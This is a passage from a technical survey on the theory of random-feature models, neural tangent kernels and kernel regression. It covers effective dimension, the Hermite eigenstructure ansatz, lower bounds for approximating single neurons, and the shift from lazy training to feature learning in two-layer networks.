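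The table shows both rules for 1,024 coordinates, 16 of them strong, and N = 32,768 neurons. The results are leading-order values for large d.

| Variance of a strong coordinate relative to a weak one | Cost, strong | Cost, weak | Random features fit | Tangent model fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | degree 1 | degree 2 |
| 8 | 128 | 1,024 | degree 2 in strong, or degree 1 in weak | degree 3 in strong, degree 2 in weak, or one weak factor times degree 2 in strong |
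| 256 | 16 | 4,096 | degree 3 in strong, or degree 1 in weak | degree 4 in strong, degree 2 in weak, or one weak factor times degree 3 in strong |

As the strong directions grow stronger, fitting functions of the weak ones requires a larger N, because the weak directions' share of the variance falls. In some cases N exceeds the required size by only a small factor. With a variance ratio of 8, for example, a quadratic in the strong coordinates requires 16,384, half of N, so at this size the model would fit it partially.

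Even with its free factor, the tangent model can need many more weights than random features. To fit a cubic in the strong coordinates at a variance ratio of 256, random features need somewhat more than 16³ = 4,096 weights. The tangent model needs somewhat more than 16² = 256 neurons with 1,024 weights each, or over 262,144 weights. Only 16 weights per neuron help with such a target. For evenly spread inputs, the two models' errors follow the same curve as the number of weights grows.

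### When kernels catch up with trained networks

Ghorbani and colleagues compared these models with trained networks on targets that depend only on the strong coordinates. Let d_0 be the number of strong coordinates and r² their variance relative to the weak ones. The cost of a strong direction is then of order

max(d_0, d/r²).

They also call this quantity the effective dimension, although it can differ widely from the ratio (Σv)²/Σv². For 16 strong coordinates out of 1,024 and r² = 8, it is 128 and the ratio is 635, because the ratio averages over all directions while the maximum describes only the strong ones.

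A network with trainable first-layer weights can avoid the dependence on r. Two nearly identical neurons with opposite output weights act like one neuron of the tangent model, so a network of width N can act like any tangent model of width N/2. If that model's first-layer directions lie among the strong coordinates, the weak coordinates no longer affect the width needed. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that a width between d_0^ℓ and d_0^(ℓ+1) is enough to fit the target up to degree ℓ + 1, for any r. Their theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them.

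Once r² reaches d/d_0, the strong coordinates together carry as much variance as all the others. The kernel's effective dimension in the strong coordinates is then d_0, and kernel ridge regression does as well as if the weak coordinates had been removed beforehand. In the 100-coordinate example, the five strong coordinates together have nine times the variance of the rest, so removing the other 95 would improve the kernel's fit only a little. If the target depends on only one of the five, a trained network can still have an advantage over the kernel.

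To test the theory, Ghorbani and colleagues used inputs with 1,024 coordinates, 16 of them strong, and a target with equal parts at degrees 2, 3 and 4. The ratio of strong to weak variance ranged from 1 to about 500. They trained roughly 10,000 models, each on about a million samples, to measure how error depends on width N. The random-feature curves for different ratios nearly coincided when plotted against log N divided by the log of the effective dimension. The neural tangent model's curves also nearly coincided, with N times the effective dimension in place of N. The theorems don't guarantee this agreement, because they assume a smooth activation with nonzero Hermite coefficients, and the experiments used the ReLU, which has a kink and no degree-3 coefficient.

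Trained networks had much lower errors, which depended less on the variance ratio. In a separate test with up to 100,000 samples, the error of a 4,096-neuron network rose as the ratio fell, though more slowly than the kernel's. The approximation theorem does not explain this rise, because it assumes unlimited data.

### Experiments on images

If kernels do well on images because a few strong directions carry the labels, they should do worse when the variance is spread out or the strong directions lose their information. Ghorbani and colleagues tested both cases by altering the training and test images in the same way.

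They first added noise to the high frequencies of Fashion-MNIST images, which keeps the low-frequency patterns but lowers their share of the variance, making them harder to learn. They compared a two-layer network with 4,096 neurons, a tangent model of the same width, a random-feature model with 321,126 neurons and about as many trainable weights as the network, and the two infinite-width kernels. Without noise, all of them had similar accuracy. As noise increased, the network's accuracy fell, but the accuracy of the other models fell much faster.

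A version with two classes of CIFAR-10 tested telling aeroplanes from cats in greyscale, with 10,000 training images. The network beat the tangent kernel by 0.6 percentage points on clean images and by 4.5 points when the noise was three times as large as the image. The test set had 2,000 images, so the gap on clean images is only 12 images.

The opposite experiment replaced the lowest frequencies with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. The strong directions kept their variance but no longer carried information about the label, so a model had to use weaker ones. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced 1.5% of the frequencies in the full ten-class CIFAR-10 and compared a small convolutional network with its tangent kernel, obtaining the following accuracies.

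| Model | Clean images | 1.5% of frequencies replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 87.7% | 84.7% |
| Its tangent kernel | 77.6% | 58.2% |

The kernel lost 19.4 points and the network lost 3.0. The kernel was already ten points behind on clean images, so even when the inputs have strong directions, a kernel doesn't match everything a convolutional network gains from training. Fully connected networks with two or three layers showed the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST, where the gap started small and widened as the noise replaced more frequencies.

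### One strong direction aligned with the target

A single high-variance input direction can be enough to make the nonlinear part of random features useful. *Random Features Outperform Linear Models* (Demir and Doğan, 2024) studies Gaussian inputs with variance 1 + θ along one direction and variance 1 along all others. The target is a function of the input's projection onto a single direction. The cosine of the angle between this direction and the high-variance one, called the alignment, determines how strongly inputs and labels are correlated. The width N, the sample size n and the dimension d grow in proportion. In this regime, Gaussian equivalence reduces random features to a noisy linear model when the inputs are evenly spread across directions.

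Let η_i be the correlation between neuron i's projection w_i·x and the target's projection, and let μ̃_k be the Hermite coefficients of the target. The average product of the neuron and the target is

Σ (μ_k μ̃_k/k!) η_i^k.

When all the η_i are tiny, only the constant and linear terms matter. Demir and Doğan prove that if the largest η_i is at most of order d^(−1/(ℓ+1)), the errors are the same as those of a noisy polynomial model. Its activation keeps the Hermite terms up to degree ℓ and replaces the rest with independent noise of equal variance:

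μ_0 + μ_1 He_1(z) + … + (μ_ℓ/ℓ!) He_ℓ(z) + noise.

For evenly spread inputs, η_i is about 1/√d and a linear model is enough. If the target's direction is the same as the strong direction, η_i is about the square root of that direction's share of the variance. For θ just below √d, this makes η_i around d^(−1/4), and a cubic is enough.

In simulations with d = 400, n = N = 500, θ = 20 and a ReLU target, Demir and Doğan compared the best linear activation with the best noisy cubic. The two activations' test errors were nearly equal for alignments up to 0.3 and separated gradually up to 0.6, and beyond that the cubic was clearly better. However, the ordinary ReLU and the softplus did worse than the best linear activation when the number of neurons was close to the number of samples, because of the error peak at N = n.

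The formula for the average product also shows that a degree helps only if both the activation and the target contain it. The ReLU has a quadratic part but no cubic part, and tanh has a cubic part but no quadratic part. Demir and Doğan found that, at full alignment, ReLU neurons needed the polynomial model for a ReLU target, while the noisy linear model was accurate enough for tanh neurons. For a tanh target, tanh neurons needed the polynomial model, and the noisy linear model was accurate enough for ReLU neurons.

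The theorem gives a sufficient degree, which may be higher than necessary. The number of samples needed to learn along a direction gives a rough estimate of the threshold. A linear function along the strong direction needs about d/θ samples, so a quadratic needs about (d/θ)², which is comparable to n only if θ is of order √d or larger. In the simulations, these estimates were 20 samples for the linear function and 400 for the quadratic, slightly fewer than the 500 samples used. The proofs assume that θ grows more slowly than √d, and in that range the benefit of the quadratic term should fade as d increases. At d = 400 constant factors still matter a great deal, since the cubic term was visible for tanh neurons even though the estimate for it is 8,000 samples.

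The strong direction held only 5% of the variance in these simulations, and the effective dimension was still 210 out of 400. A modest change in the spread of the inputs can therefore make a quadratic learnable if the target lies along the strong direction.

In a revised and retitled version of the paper, Demir and Doğan extend the argument to several strong directions. The proofs cover only odd activations, which exclude the ReLU, but simulations and tests on CIFAR-10 showed the same transition for the ReLU and softplus.

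### The Hermite eigenstructure ansatz

The block model gives only powers of d and requires groups of equal variances. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (October 2025) gives a formula that covers any set of variances and includes the constants. The formula is called the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form for a solution). It applies to kernels that depend only on the two inputs' lengths and inner product, such as those of fully connected networks.

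The recipe needs the kernel and the covariance of the data. Let r be the root-mean-square length of the inputs, and expand the kernel for inputs of exactly this length:

K(x, x′) = Σ (c_k/k!) (x·x′)^k.

Now choose a degree α_i for every principal direction, with total degree k = α_1 + … + α_d. The approximate eigenfunction and eigenvalue are

He_{α_1}(z_1) · … · He_{α_d}(z_d), up to a constant factor, and c_k · v_1^(α_1) · … · v_d^(α_d).

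For the random-feature kernel, c_k is μ_k² divided by the k-th power of the total variance, so the eigenvalue is μ_k² p_1^(α_1) … p_d^(α_d). When the variance is spread evenly across the d input directions, the eigenvalue is μ_k² d^(−k), as in the shrinkage formula for the sphere.

Hermite polynomials arise because the eigenfunctions have to be orthogonal. Suppose a single Gaussian input x has variance v, and the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/(2s²)) has a width s much larger than the spread of the data. The kernel is then close to a sum of products of the features 1, x/s, x²/(√2 s²) and so on, each much smaller than the one before. The largest eigenfunction is nearly constant, and the next is nearly proportional to x. The third comes from x², which overlaps with the constant. Removing the overlap leaves x² − v, which is v times He_2 of the standardised input. Each extra degree multiplies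 the eigenvalue by about v/s². If x were uniform on [−1, 1], the same steps would give Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal under that distribution.

Two theorems make this precise for Gaussian data with any covariance. For the Gaussian kernel, the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions converge to the ansatz as the width s goes to infinity. For a kernel that depends only on x·x′, with c_{k+1} at most ε times c_k, they converge as ε goes to 0, at a rate proportional to ε. In both limits the kernel becomes almost constant, but the theorems still give the relative sizes of the small eigenvalues, which determine what kernel regression learns after the constant.

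### High degree along strong directions, low degree along weak ones

The eigenvalues suggest that it is better to keep the polynomials whose inverse eigenvalues are below some threshold than to truncate by total degree. In the example with five strong coordinates out of 100, each strong factor multiplies the inverse eigenvalue by about 5.6, which gives roughly 953 for a quartic in the strong coordinates. A single weak coordinate has an inverse eigenvalue of roughly 950, so one weak factor counts about as much toward the threshold as four strong ones.

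With a budget of 1,000, the truncated expansion contains all 126 monomials of degree up to 4 in the five strong coordinates and 95 linear terms in the weak ones, for a total of 221 terms. An expansion up to total degree 4 in all 100 coordinates would have 4,598,126. Products of a strong and a weak coordinate require a budget of 5,278 and enter at the same stage as quintics in the strong coordinates. If the same variance were spread evenly across all 100 coordinates, a budget of 1,000 would admit only the constant and the linear terms.

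The activation adjusts this order through μ_k², and a degree whose coefficient is zero stays missing however strong the direction.

### Predicting learning curves

The eigenvalues lead to a prediction of the test error through equations that several groups derived earlier. Let κ_i be the eigenvalues and λ the ridge penalty, and let t be the positive solution of

Σ κ_i/(κ_i + t) + λ/t = n.

The shrinkage factor for the target's i-th component is then κ_i/(κ_i + t). The test error is an overfitting factor times the sum of the label noise variance and the mean square of the part of the target that the fit misses. These equations are exact only in idealised limits but are accurate in practice even for moderate n.

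The sum has infinitely many terms, and the discarded terms matter for kernels with a kink. The paper uses 30,000 polynomials and adds the total of the remaining eigenvalues to the ridge penalty, just as a truncated kernel needs γ added to its diagonal.

The prediction also requires the target's coefficients, which the covariance does not contain. The paper estimates them from 80,000 labelled examples. On real images the Hermite polynomials are not exactly orthogonal, so a direct estimate counts some of the target's variance more than once. Orthogonalising the sampled polynomials one after another, from low degree to high, corrects this. The same coefficients work for every kernel, and the method never computes the eigenvalues of a kernel matrix.

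The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones for Gaussian and ReLU tangent kernels and for the Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/s), which has a cusp at x = x′. The datasets included ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and CIFAR-5m, which has over five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. Some targets were single Hermite polynomials of the image coordinates, and others were real labels, such as vehicles against animals. For the polynomial targets, the method also predicted how many samples would bring the squared error down to 0.5, including the constant factor. Predictions made by treating the images as Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction were far off, which is direct evidence that the unequal variances shape these curves.

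Trained networks also learned polynomials in the same order as kernels. In the paper's experiments, three-layer ReLU networks with feature learning were each trained on a single polynomial target. Their training time grew as the inverse square root of the predicted eigenvalue, both for Gaussian data and for CIFAR-5m. In networks that stayed close to their starting weights, it grew as the inverse of the eigenvalue. Feature learning therefore narrowed the gap in training time between polynomials with large and small eigenvalues.

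### Where the ansatz breaks down

The derivation requires each degree to have much smaller eigenvalues than the degree below, so c_{k+1} v_1 must be much smaller than c_k, where v_1 is the largest variance. A narrow Gaussian kernel violates this condition. On synthetic data with v_1 of about 0.83, the predictions failed once the kernel's width fell to about 1. Large random offsets in a ReLU network have the same effect as a wide kernel. In the ImageNet tests, the offsets supplied three quarters of the variance inside each neuron.

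Kernels with a kink also need a high effective dimension. The coefficients c_k describe the kernel for inputs of a single length, but the squared length of a Gaussian input has a relative variance of 2/d_eff, so at an effective dimension of 6.2 its standard deviation is 57% of its mean. An effective dimension of about 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel, while the smooth Gaussian kernel worked at much lower values. Unprocessed CIFAR-5m images have an effective dimension of only about 9. For the Laplace and ReLU kernels, the paper therefore partly evened out the variances of the image data and rescaled every image to the same length. This raised the effective dimension to about 21 for SVHN and 40 for ImageNet. Without the rescaling, the Laplace kernel's predictions on real labels were poor.

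For these kernels, adding more degrees eventually makes the ansatz worse. The predicted eigenvalue along the strongest direction falls until a degree of about r²/v_1 (around 6 for a direction with 18% of the variance), then rises without limit because the coefficients c_k grow so quickly. The power series diverges for inputs longer than r, as about half of all Gaussian inputs are. Truncating the ansatz, usually at a degree between 5 and 10, gave good predictions in the paper.

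The data must also be close enough to Gaussian, although the paper gives no precise test for this. Along the strongest principal directions, the coordinates are nearly Gaussian for CIFAR-10 images, less so for SVHN, still less for handwritten digits (MNIST), and not at all for a table of mushroom characteristics. The predicted eigenvalues became less accurate in the same order. For the mushroom data they were wrong but still roughly followed the trend of the true ones.

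## A target made of a single neuron

A single neuron is the simplest target that a network can represent exactly. The target is f(x) = σ(v·x), where v is a fixed unit vector, and a network with one neuron reproduces it once its weight vector equals v. A random-feature model has to approximate it by combining neurons that point in other directions, which can take millions of neurons in high dimension.

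### The error for a fixed neuron

For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the degree rule gives the error directly. Ghorbani and colleagues apply it to this target. With N between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the random-feature model's error tends to

Σ_{k>ℓ} μ_k²/k!,

which is the neuron's own mean square above degree ℓ. For the tangent model the sum starts one degree higher. The result holds for every fixed direction v, and larger output weights do not lower the error. The features may have a different activation from the target, under the usual condition on their Hermite coefficients.

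The table applies this to a ReLU target with d = 100. The rows change at widths B(100, k), the number of independent polynomials of degree k.

| Random neurons | Highest degree fitted | Share of the target's mean square missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 5,049 | 1 | 18.2% |
| 5,049 to 4.4 million | 2 | 2.3% |
| 4.4 million to 1.6 billion | 4 | 0.9% |
| 1.6 billion to 324 billion | 6 | 0.5% |

The table has no row for degree 3 because the ReLU has no degree-3 part. The guarantee in the last two rows requires features such as the ReLU shifted by 0.5, whose low-degree coefficients are all nonzero.

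In practice the error falls gradually around each of these widths. The counting argument for quadratic targets shows that, at any width N, the model misses on average at least a fraction 1 − N/B(d, k) of the degree-k part. At d = 100, the model misses at least about 15% of the ReLU's mean square with a thousand neurons and about 2% with a million.

The tangent model needs fewer neurons. With 1,000 neurons it has 100,000 weights, enough to fit all the quadratics, so it misses about 2.3% of the target's mean square. Reducing the error further takes more than 44,000 neurons, because the degree-4 part needs 4.4 million weights. The first table also applies to sample size, with n in place of N. An infinitely wide random-feature model trained on 20,000 examples of one ReLU neuron also misses about 2.3%, and another 20,000 examples hardly help.

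Ghorbani and colleagues extend the argument to any bounded, smooth, non-polynomial function of a fixed number of projections. The frozen models keep a nonzero error at every width that is a fixed power of d. A network with a fixed number of neurons can approximate the same function as closely as desired if its weight vectors lie in the space the projections span.

### Shifted and steep neurons

A low-degree polynomial approximates the unshifted ReLU fairly well, since 82% of the ReLU's mean square is constant or linear. Lengthening the weight vector doesn't change that share, because max(sz, 0) = s·max(z, 0) for positive s, so every degree grows by the same factor. Shifting the kink does move the mean square to higher degrees. For example, max(z − 2, 0) is zero on all but one input in 44, and a low-degree polynomial cannot stay near zero on those inputs and still rise where z exceeds 2.

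For activations that level off, the length of the weight vector matters as well. Take the S-shaped curve σ(z) = 2Φ(z) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. If the weight vector has length s, the average of σ(s·u)σ(s·u′) over Gaussian variables u and u′ with correlation ρ is

(2/π) arcsin(qρ), with q = s²/(1 + s²).

The coefficient of ρ^k in this series contains the factor q^k. A short weight vector makes q small, which shrinks the high-degree terms. As s grows, q approaches 1, and the neuron approaches a step function.

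The table shows the share of the neuron's mean square that remains after a fit up to each degree.

| Target neuron | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no shift | 18.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| ReLU, shift 1 | 57.4% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| ReLU, shift 2 | 89.8% | 64.5% | 30.8% | 11.9% |
| S-curve, weight length 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| S-curve, weight length 3 | 19.6% | 19.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
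| S-curve, weight length 10 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 19.4% | 19.4% |

At d = 100, a random-feature model with 20,000 neurons fits the polynomial components of the target up to degree 2. It misses 2.3% of the unshifted ReLU and almost two thirds of the ReLU with shift 2, although each target is a single neuron.

### Polynomials from a first layer that barely moves

In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) asked to what extent random features can explain the success of wide networks. They proved one result supporting this explanation and one against it.

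In the favourable result, stochastic gradient descent trains both layers of a two-layer network with a smooth (analytic) activation, on inputs of length at most 1 with labels of ±1. The result covers any polynomial of degree at most k that has coefficients of size at most α and uses only degrees in the activation's Taylor series. If the network is wide enough, its expected hinge loss comes within ε of the polynomial's at some point in training, whatever the distribution of the data.

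The proof has three steps.

- With a small learning rate and a limited number of steps, the first layer stays close to its starting values. The trained network then does at least about as well as any random-feature model with small enough output weights.
- A random-feature model with N neurons approximates any weighted average of neurons over all random weights. The largest error over the inputs falls as 1/√N.
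- Every polynomial of the permitted kind is such an average. Yehudai and Shamir build the weighting function from Legendre polynomials and bound its size by β = α^k (A/a)^k (12d)^(2k²), where a and A are the smallest and largest of the Taylor coefficients involved.

The required width grows as β⁶. For fixed k this is a power of d, but the power is 12k², and at d = 100 and k = 2 the factor β⁶ alone exceeds 10^147. By comparison, the degree rule gives a width of somewhat more than 5,049 for quadratics on the sphere. Part of the difference arises because Yehudai and Shamir's guarantee covers every input distribution and bounds the largest error instead of the average. They also aimed for a simple proof over a sharp bound. Their result is useful mainly for showing that a width polynomial in d is enough for any fixed degree.

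### A neuron that needs exponentially many features

The unfavourable result uses standard Gaussian inputs and a target max(w*·x + b*, 0), where w* has length d³ and the offset b* is at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size. Suppose that a model combines N random features, with output weights of size at most U, and approximates this neuron to within a fixed small error, which the theorem sets at 1/50. Then

N·U ≥ exp(c d)/(200 d⁴)

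for some constant c > 0. Either the width or the output weights must grow exponentially with the dimension.

Yehudai and Shamir prove two versions of this result. In the first, each feature can be any function of a random linear map of the input, which includes deep networks with random weights, and the bound holds for every direction of w*. The second allows features from any distribution, such as those of the tangent model or of a kernel evaluated at the training inputs, but it shows only that some neuron is hard to approximate.

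The proof uses a triangle wave ψ(t) that oscillates between −1 and 1 with period 4. For |t| ≤ 6d² + 1, the wave is a sum of about 6d² ReLUs with different offsets, each multiplied by at most 2, plus a constant. The proof then applies ψ to w·x, where w has length d. The projection has standard deviation d, so the wave passes through many periods as the input varies.

Such a wave consists almost entirely of high-degree components. For a sine of a standard Gaussian variable with frequency ω, the mean square is distributed over the odd degrees in proportion to the Poisson probabilities with mean ω². The wave's main frequency is πd/2, so its typical degree is about 2.5d², or 25,000 when d = 100. There are so many independent polynomials of that degree that any fixed function has almost no overlap with a wave in a random direction. Yehudai and Shamir bound the average squared overlap between the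 wave and a fixed function g by a constant times E[g²] exp(−cd).

A combination of N features with output weights up to U therefore overlaps with the wave by at most about N·U·exp(−cd). The wave has a mean square of at least 1/6, and a good approximation needs an overlap of the same order, so N·U must be exponentially large in d.

The last step extends the bound from the wave to a single neuron. If a model could approximate every ReLU in the sum to a root-mean-square error of ε with moderate output weights, adding the approximations would reproduce the wave to within 12d²ε. For ε below about 0.03/d², this would contradict the bound on N·U, so at least one of the ReLUs is hard to approximate. Multiplying that ReLU by d² makes the error constant and increases the length of its weight vector from d to d³. The random weights have no preferred direction, so the argument applies to every direction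 of w*.

### The accuracy behind the exponential bound

The exponential bound is compatible with the first table, in which a few thousand features capture 98% of a ReLU neuron, because the bound concerns much smaller relative errors. A ReLU with a weight vector of length d³ can have outputs of order d³, so an error of 1/50 is tiny by comparison. Dividing the neuron by d³ gives a weight vector of length 1, and the bound then applies only to root-mean-square errors below about 1/(50d³), as Yehudai and Shamir's remark on the trade-off implies. At d = 100, this threshold is 0.00000002. A polynomial would need a degree of around two billion to approximate the unshifted ReLU that closely under Gaussian inputs.

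Counting polynomials shows that approximating an ordinary unshifted neuron takes exponentially many random neurons, even at much lower accuracy. On the sphere, the part of the unshifted ReLU above degree d has a root mean square of about 0.12·d^(−3/4). There are about 3 × 10^58 independent polynomials of degree 100 in 100 variables. With fewer than 10^58 random neurons, the root-mean-square error therefore stays above about 0.0027, averaging the squared error over the random weights. This lower bound is more than 100,000 times the error in Yehudai and Shamir's theorem, and it holds for output weights of any size.

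When the permitted error is a fixed share of the neuron's size, a fixed degree is enough and the width is polynomial in d. The width becomes exponential when the permitted error shrinks so fast with d that the required degree reaches the order of d. Hsu and colleagues prove bounds for the cube that follow the same pattern, with the width becoming exponential in d once the ratio L/ε of Lipschitz constant to permitted error reaches about √d. A ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it stays in the polynomial range for any fixed ε. With a weight vector of length d³ and a fixed error, L/ε is of order d³, which is in the exponential range.

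### Choosing the neuron before or after the features

A lower bound can also be stronger when the target is chosen after the features. Suppose the target is linear, d = 100, and the features are 50 random projections of the input. If the target direction is fixed in advance, the features capture half of the target's variance on average. For such a target, Yehudai and Shamir prove that any number of projections up to d/2 leaves at least a quarter of the variance uncaptured, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in d. If the target direction is chosen after the features, it can be perpendicular to all 50 projection directions, and the model then captures none of the variance.

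Ghorbani and colleagues prove their error formula for a neuron fixed in advance, and they describe Yehudai and Shamir's neuron as chosen by an adversary who knows the features. That does not match the current version of Yehudai and Shamir's theorems, which fix the weight vector before drawing the features. The description may refer to an earlier version, since the acknowledgements mention a bug in one.

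The theorem is stated for one offset that works for nearly all draws of the features, but the proof chooses the offset after the draw. It shows by contradiction that, for nearly every draw, at least one of about 6d² candidate offsets gives a hard neuron. If the offset must be fixed before the draw, the same argument guarantees only that some offset gives a hard neuron with probability at least about 1/(6d²). The counting bound on the sphere avoids this problem because its neuron has no offset.

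Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the output weights was unnecessary. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, strengthened the lower bound and resolved the question with a limit on the number of features alone. Take t functions, each with mean square 1 and all mutually orthogonal, and draw N features from any distribution that does not depend on which function is the target. If the features are to approximate every one of the functions with an expected squared error of at most η, then

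N ≥ (1 − η) t.

The functions need not be exactly orthogonal, but the bound weakens as they overlap more. A standard example is the set of parity functions, each of which is the product of some subset of ±1 inputs. With 20 inputs there are 2²⁰ of them, so explaining at least half of the mean square of every one takes at least 524,288 features. The hard function can be chosen before the features are drawn, and the bound holds however large the output weights are.

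### Polynomial functions of one projection

A single neuron is a single-index target, g(v·x), where g is called the link. When g is a polynomial of degree p, the degree rule implies that kernel ridge regression needs well over d^p samples to fit all of it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, put the number at d^p or more, approximately, and *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) likewise gives a power of d whose exponent is proportional to the degree.

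How much this matters depends on how the link's mean square is split across degrees. The link z + 0.1(z³ − 3z) has degree 3, but 94% of its mean square is linear. At d = 100, a few thousand samples are enough to learn the linear part, while learning the remaining 6% takes as many samples as learning the pure cubic x_1³ − 3x_1.

A better kernel doesn't avoid this requirement unless its designer knows something about v. For any kernel, the n functions K(x, x_i) that the fit combines depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. So on the sphere, if v is equally likely to point in any direction, the counting argument shows that the fit captures on average at most a fraction n/B(d, k) of the degree-k part of the target. Kamath and colleagues prove the general result, in which their limit on the number of features also applies to the number of samples.

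Their bound is for squared error. They warn that the same technique is unlikely to give a strong bound on the share of inputs that a kernel misclassifies, since such a bound would settle a long-standing question in circuit complexity. A kernel that leaves much of a target's mean square unexplained may still get most of the signs right. For example, the best linear fit to a step function with values ±1 leaves 36% of the mean square unexplained but has the correct sign for every input.

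### How many samples the target requires

These lower bounds don't imply that the target is hard to learn by other methods. If the activation is known, the only unknowns are the d coordinates of v. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a result that, under technical conditions on the activation, gradient descent on a single neuron needs a constant times d log d samples, after which its error falls as (d log d)/n. At d = 100, d log d is about 460, while a kernel needs millions of samples to capture more than 99% of a ReLU neuron.

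*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) credits Chen and Meka with a 2020 method that also learns polynomial links from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, by first applying a nonlinear transformation to the labels. The exponent of d no longer depends on the degree p. Little improvement is possible, because *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) proves that, under a regularity condition on the link, any method needs a number of samples proportional to d to recover the direction.

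Ordinary gradient training of the first layer falls between these two extremes. The number of samples it needs depends mainly on the information exponent s, the lowest degree above 0 that appears in the link, whereas the number a kernel needs depends on the highest degree. Chen and colleagues' bound for a two-layer network with a trained first layer is about d^(s/2+2) samples, up to logarithmic factors. For a degree-4 link with a linear part, s = 1 and the bound is d^2.5, against d^4 for a kernel. If the link is a pure degree-4 Hermite polynomial, s = 4 and the bound is d^4, no better than the kernel's.

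## A first layer changed by training

The limits on random features and fixed kernels apply while the first-layer weights stay near their random starting values. Whether gradient descent keeps them there depends on the output scale, network width and step size. If the weights move, they can turn toward the few directions the target depends on. The network can then fit a high-degree polynomial in those directions from far fewer samples than a fixed kernel needs.

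### Output scale, width and step size

A network stays close to its tangent expansion if its loss can fall a long way before the derivatives of its output with respect to the weights change much. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, turned this into a condition for squared loss. Let D₁ and D₂ be the sizes of the first and second derivatives of the output at the starting weights, and let E be the distance between the starting output and the labels. Training follows the linearised model closely if

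E · D₂ / D₁² is much smaller than 1.

Multiplying the output by a constant α multiplies D₂ by α and D₁² by α². If the starting output is zero, E doesn't change, so the ratio falls as 1/α. The weights then move a distance of order 1/α, because α amplifies the effect of even a small movement enough for the output to reach the labels. The trained network differs from its linearised version by order 1/α. With a large enough output scale, a network of any width can be "lazy" in this sense.

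The effect of width depends on the factor c in front of the sum over neurons. For a two-layer network, Chizat and colleagues bound the ratio by order 1/√N + 1/(Nc). With c = 1/√N, the bound goes to zero as the network widens, which gives the kernel limit. With c = 1/N, the bound stays of order 1. Each neuron then contributes only 1/N of the output, so the neurons have to move by order 1 to fit the labels, however many there are. This is the mean-field limit. Large starting weights have the same effect as a large α, since doubling every weight in a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms quadruples its output.

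In one simulation, Chizat and colleagues trained 50 ReLU neurons on 1,000 samples of a three-neuron target at d = 100. The test loss rose with the size of the starting weights and levelled off at the loss of the linearised model.

These results describe gradient descent with very small steps, and a single large step can take the weights out of the linear region. Long training can do the same under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, because the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow and the weights never settle. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that a network of any finite width eventually departs from its infinite-width kernel under this loss. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) identifies some conditions under which a classifier can still be lazy.

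### Measuring the change in the kernel

The tangent kernel of a network can be computed at any point in training, by taking the derivatives of the output with respect to all weights at two inputs and forming their inner product. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, used its relative change,

‖K_end − K_start‖ / ‖K_start‖,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries over pairs of test inputs. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers, an output factor of α/√N and a smooth activation, and varied α over eleven orders of magnitude.

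The results for different widths fell on a single curve when plotted against α√N. When α√N was well above 1, the relative change in the kernel was about 1/(α√N), so a network with 10,000 neurons per layer and α = 1 would change its kernel by about 1%, up to a constant factor. When α√N was well below 1, the change grew as (α√N)^(−1.3), which at α√N = 0.01 is roughly 400 times the size of the starting kernel.

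Geiger and colleagues explain the boundary by comparing two training times. The inputs to the neurons take a time of about α√N to change by order 1, whereas a lazy network fits its labels in a time of order 1. If α√N is large, training finishes before the kernel has changed.

A network that leaves the lazy regime still has a kernel description, but its kernel depends on the labels. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, the loss at an input z falls at a rate equal to the average, over the training examples z_i, of the inner product between the loss gradients at z and z_i. Adding this up over the whole of training gives

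final loss at z = starting loss at z − (1/n) Σ K_path(z, z_i),

where K_path is the accumulated inner product. Chen, Wang and colleagues use this loss path kernel to bound the gap between training and test error. It offers no shortcut to a polynomial approximation, because computing it requires training the network first.

### One large gradient step

*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) analyzes what the first layer learns in a case simple enough to work out by hand. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on r projections of the input, with r much smaller than the input dimension d. The network has N ReLU neurons with output weights of ±1 and first-layer weight vectors of length about 1. The neurons start in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is zero.

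Training has two stages. The first is one large gradient step on the first-layer weights, with a penalty chosen to erase their starting values. The second draws random offsets for the neurons and fits only the output weights, using ridge regression.

For a neuron with weight vector w and output weight a, the gradient at the start is −2a times the average of f(x)·x over the inputs for which w·x is positive. Damian and colleagues expand this average in powers of w. They first subtract the mean and the best linear fit from the labels, since these would otherwise dominate the expansion. The leading term is then

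Hw/√(2π),

where H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the target, averaged over the inputs.

If the target depends on a single direction, so that f(x) = g(v·x), then H = μ̃_2 vvᵀ, where μ̃_2 is the degree-2 Hermite coefficient of g. The leading term is therefore a multiple of v for every neuron. Its size is proportional to w·v, which is about 1/√d for a random w. A step size of about √d gives new weights of order 1 that all lie close to the line through v. With r directions, H maps each random starting vector to a random vector in the r-dimensional space that the target depends on. The second stage is then a random-feature fit in r variables instead of d.

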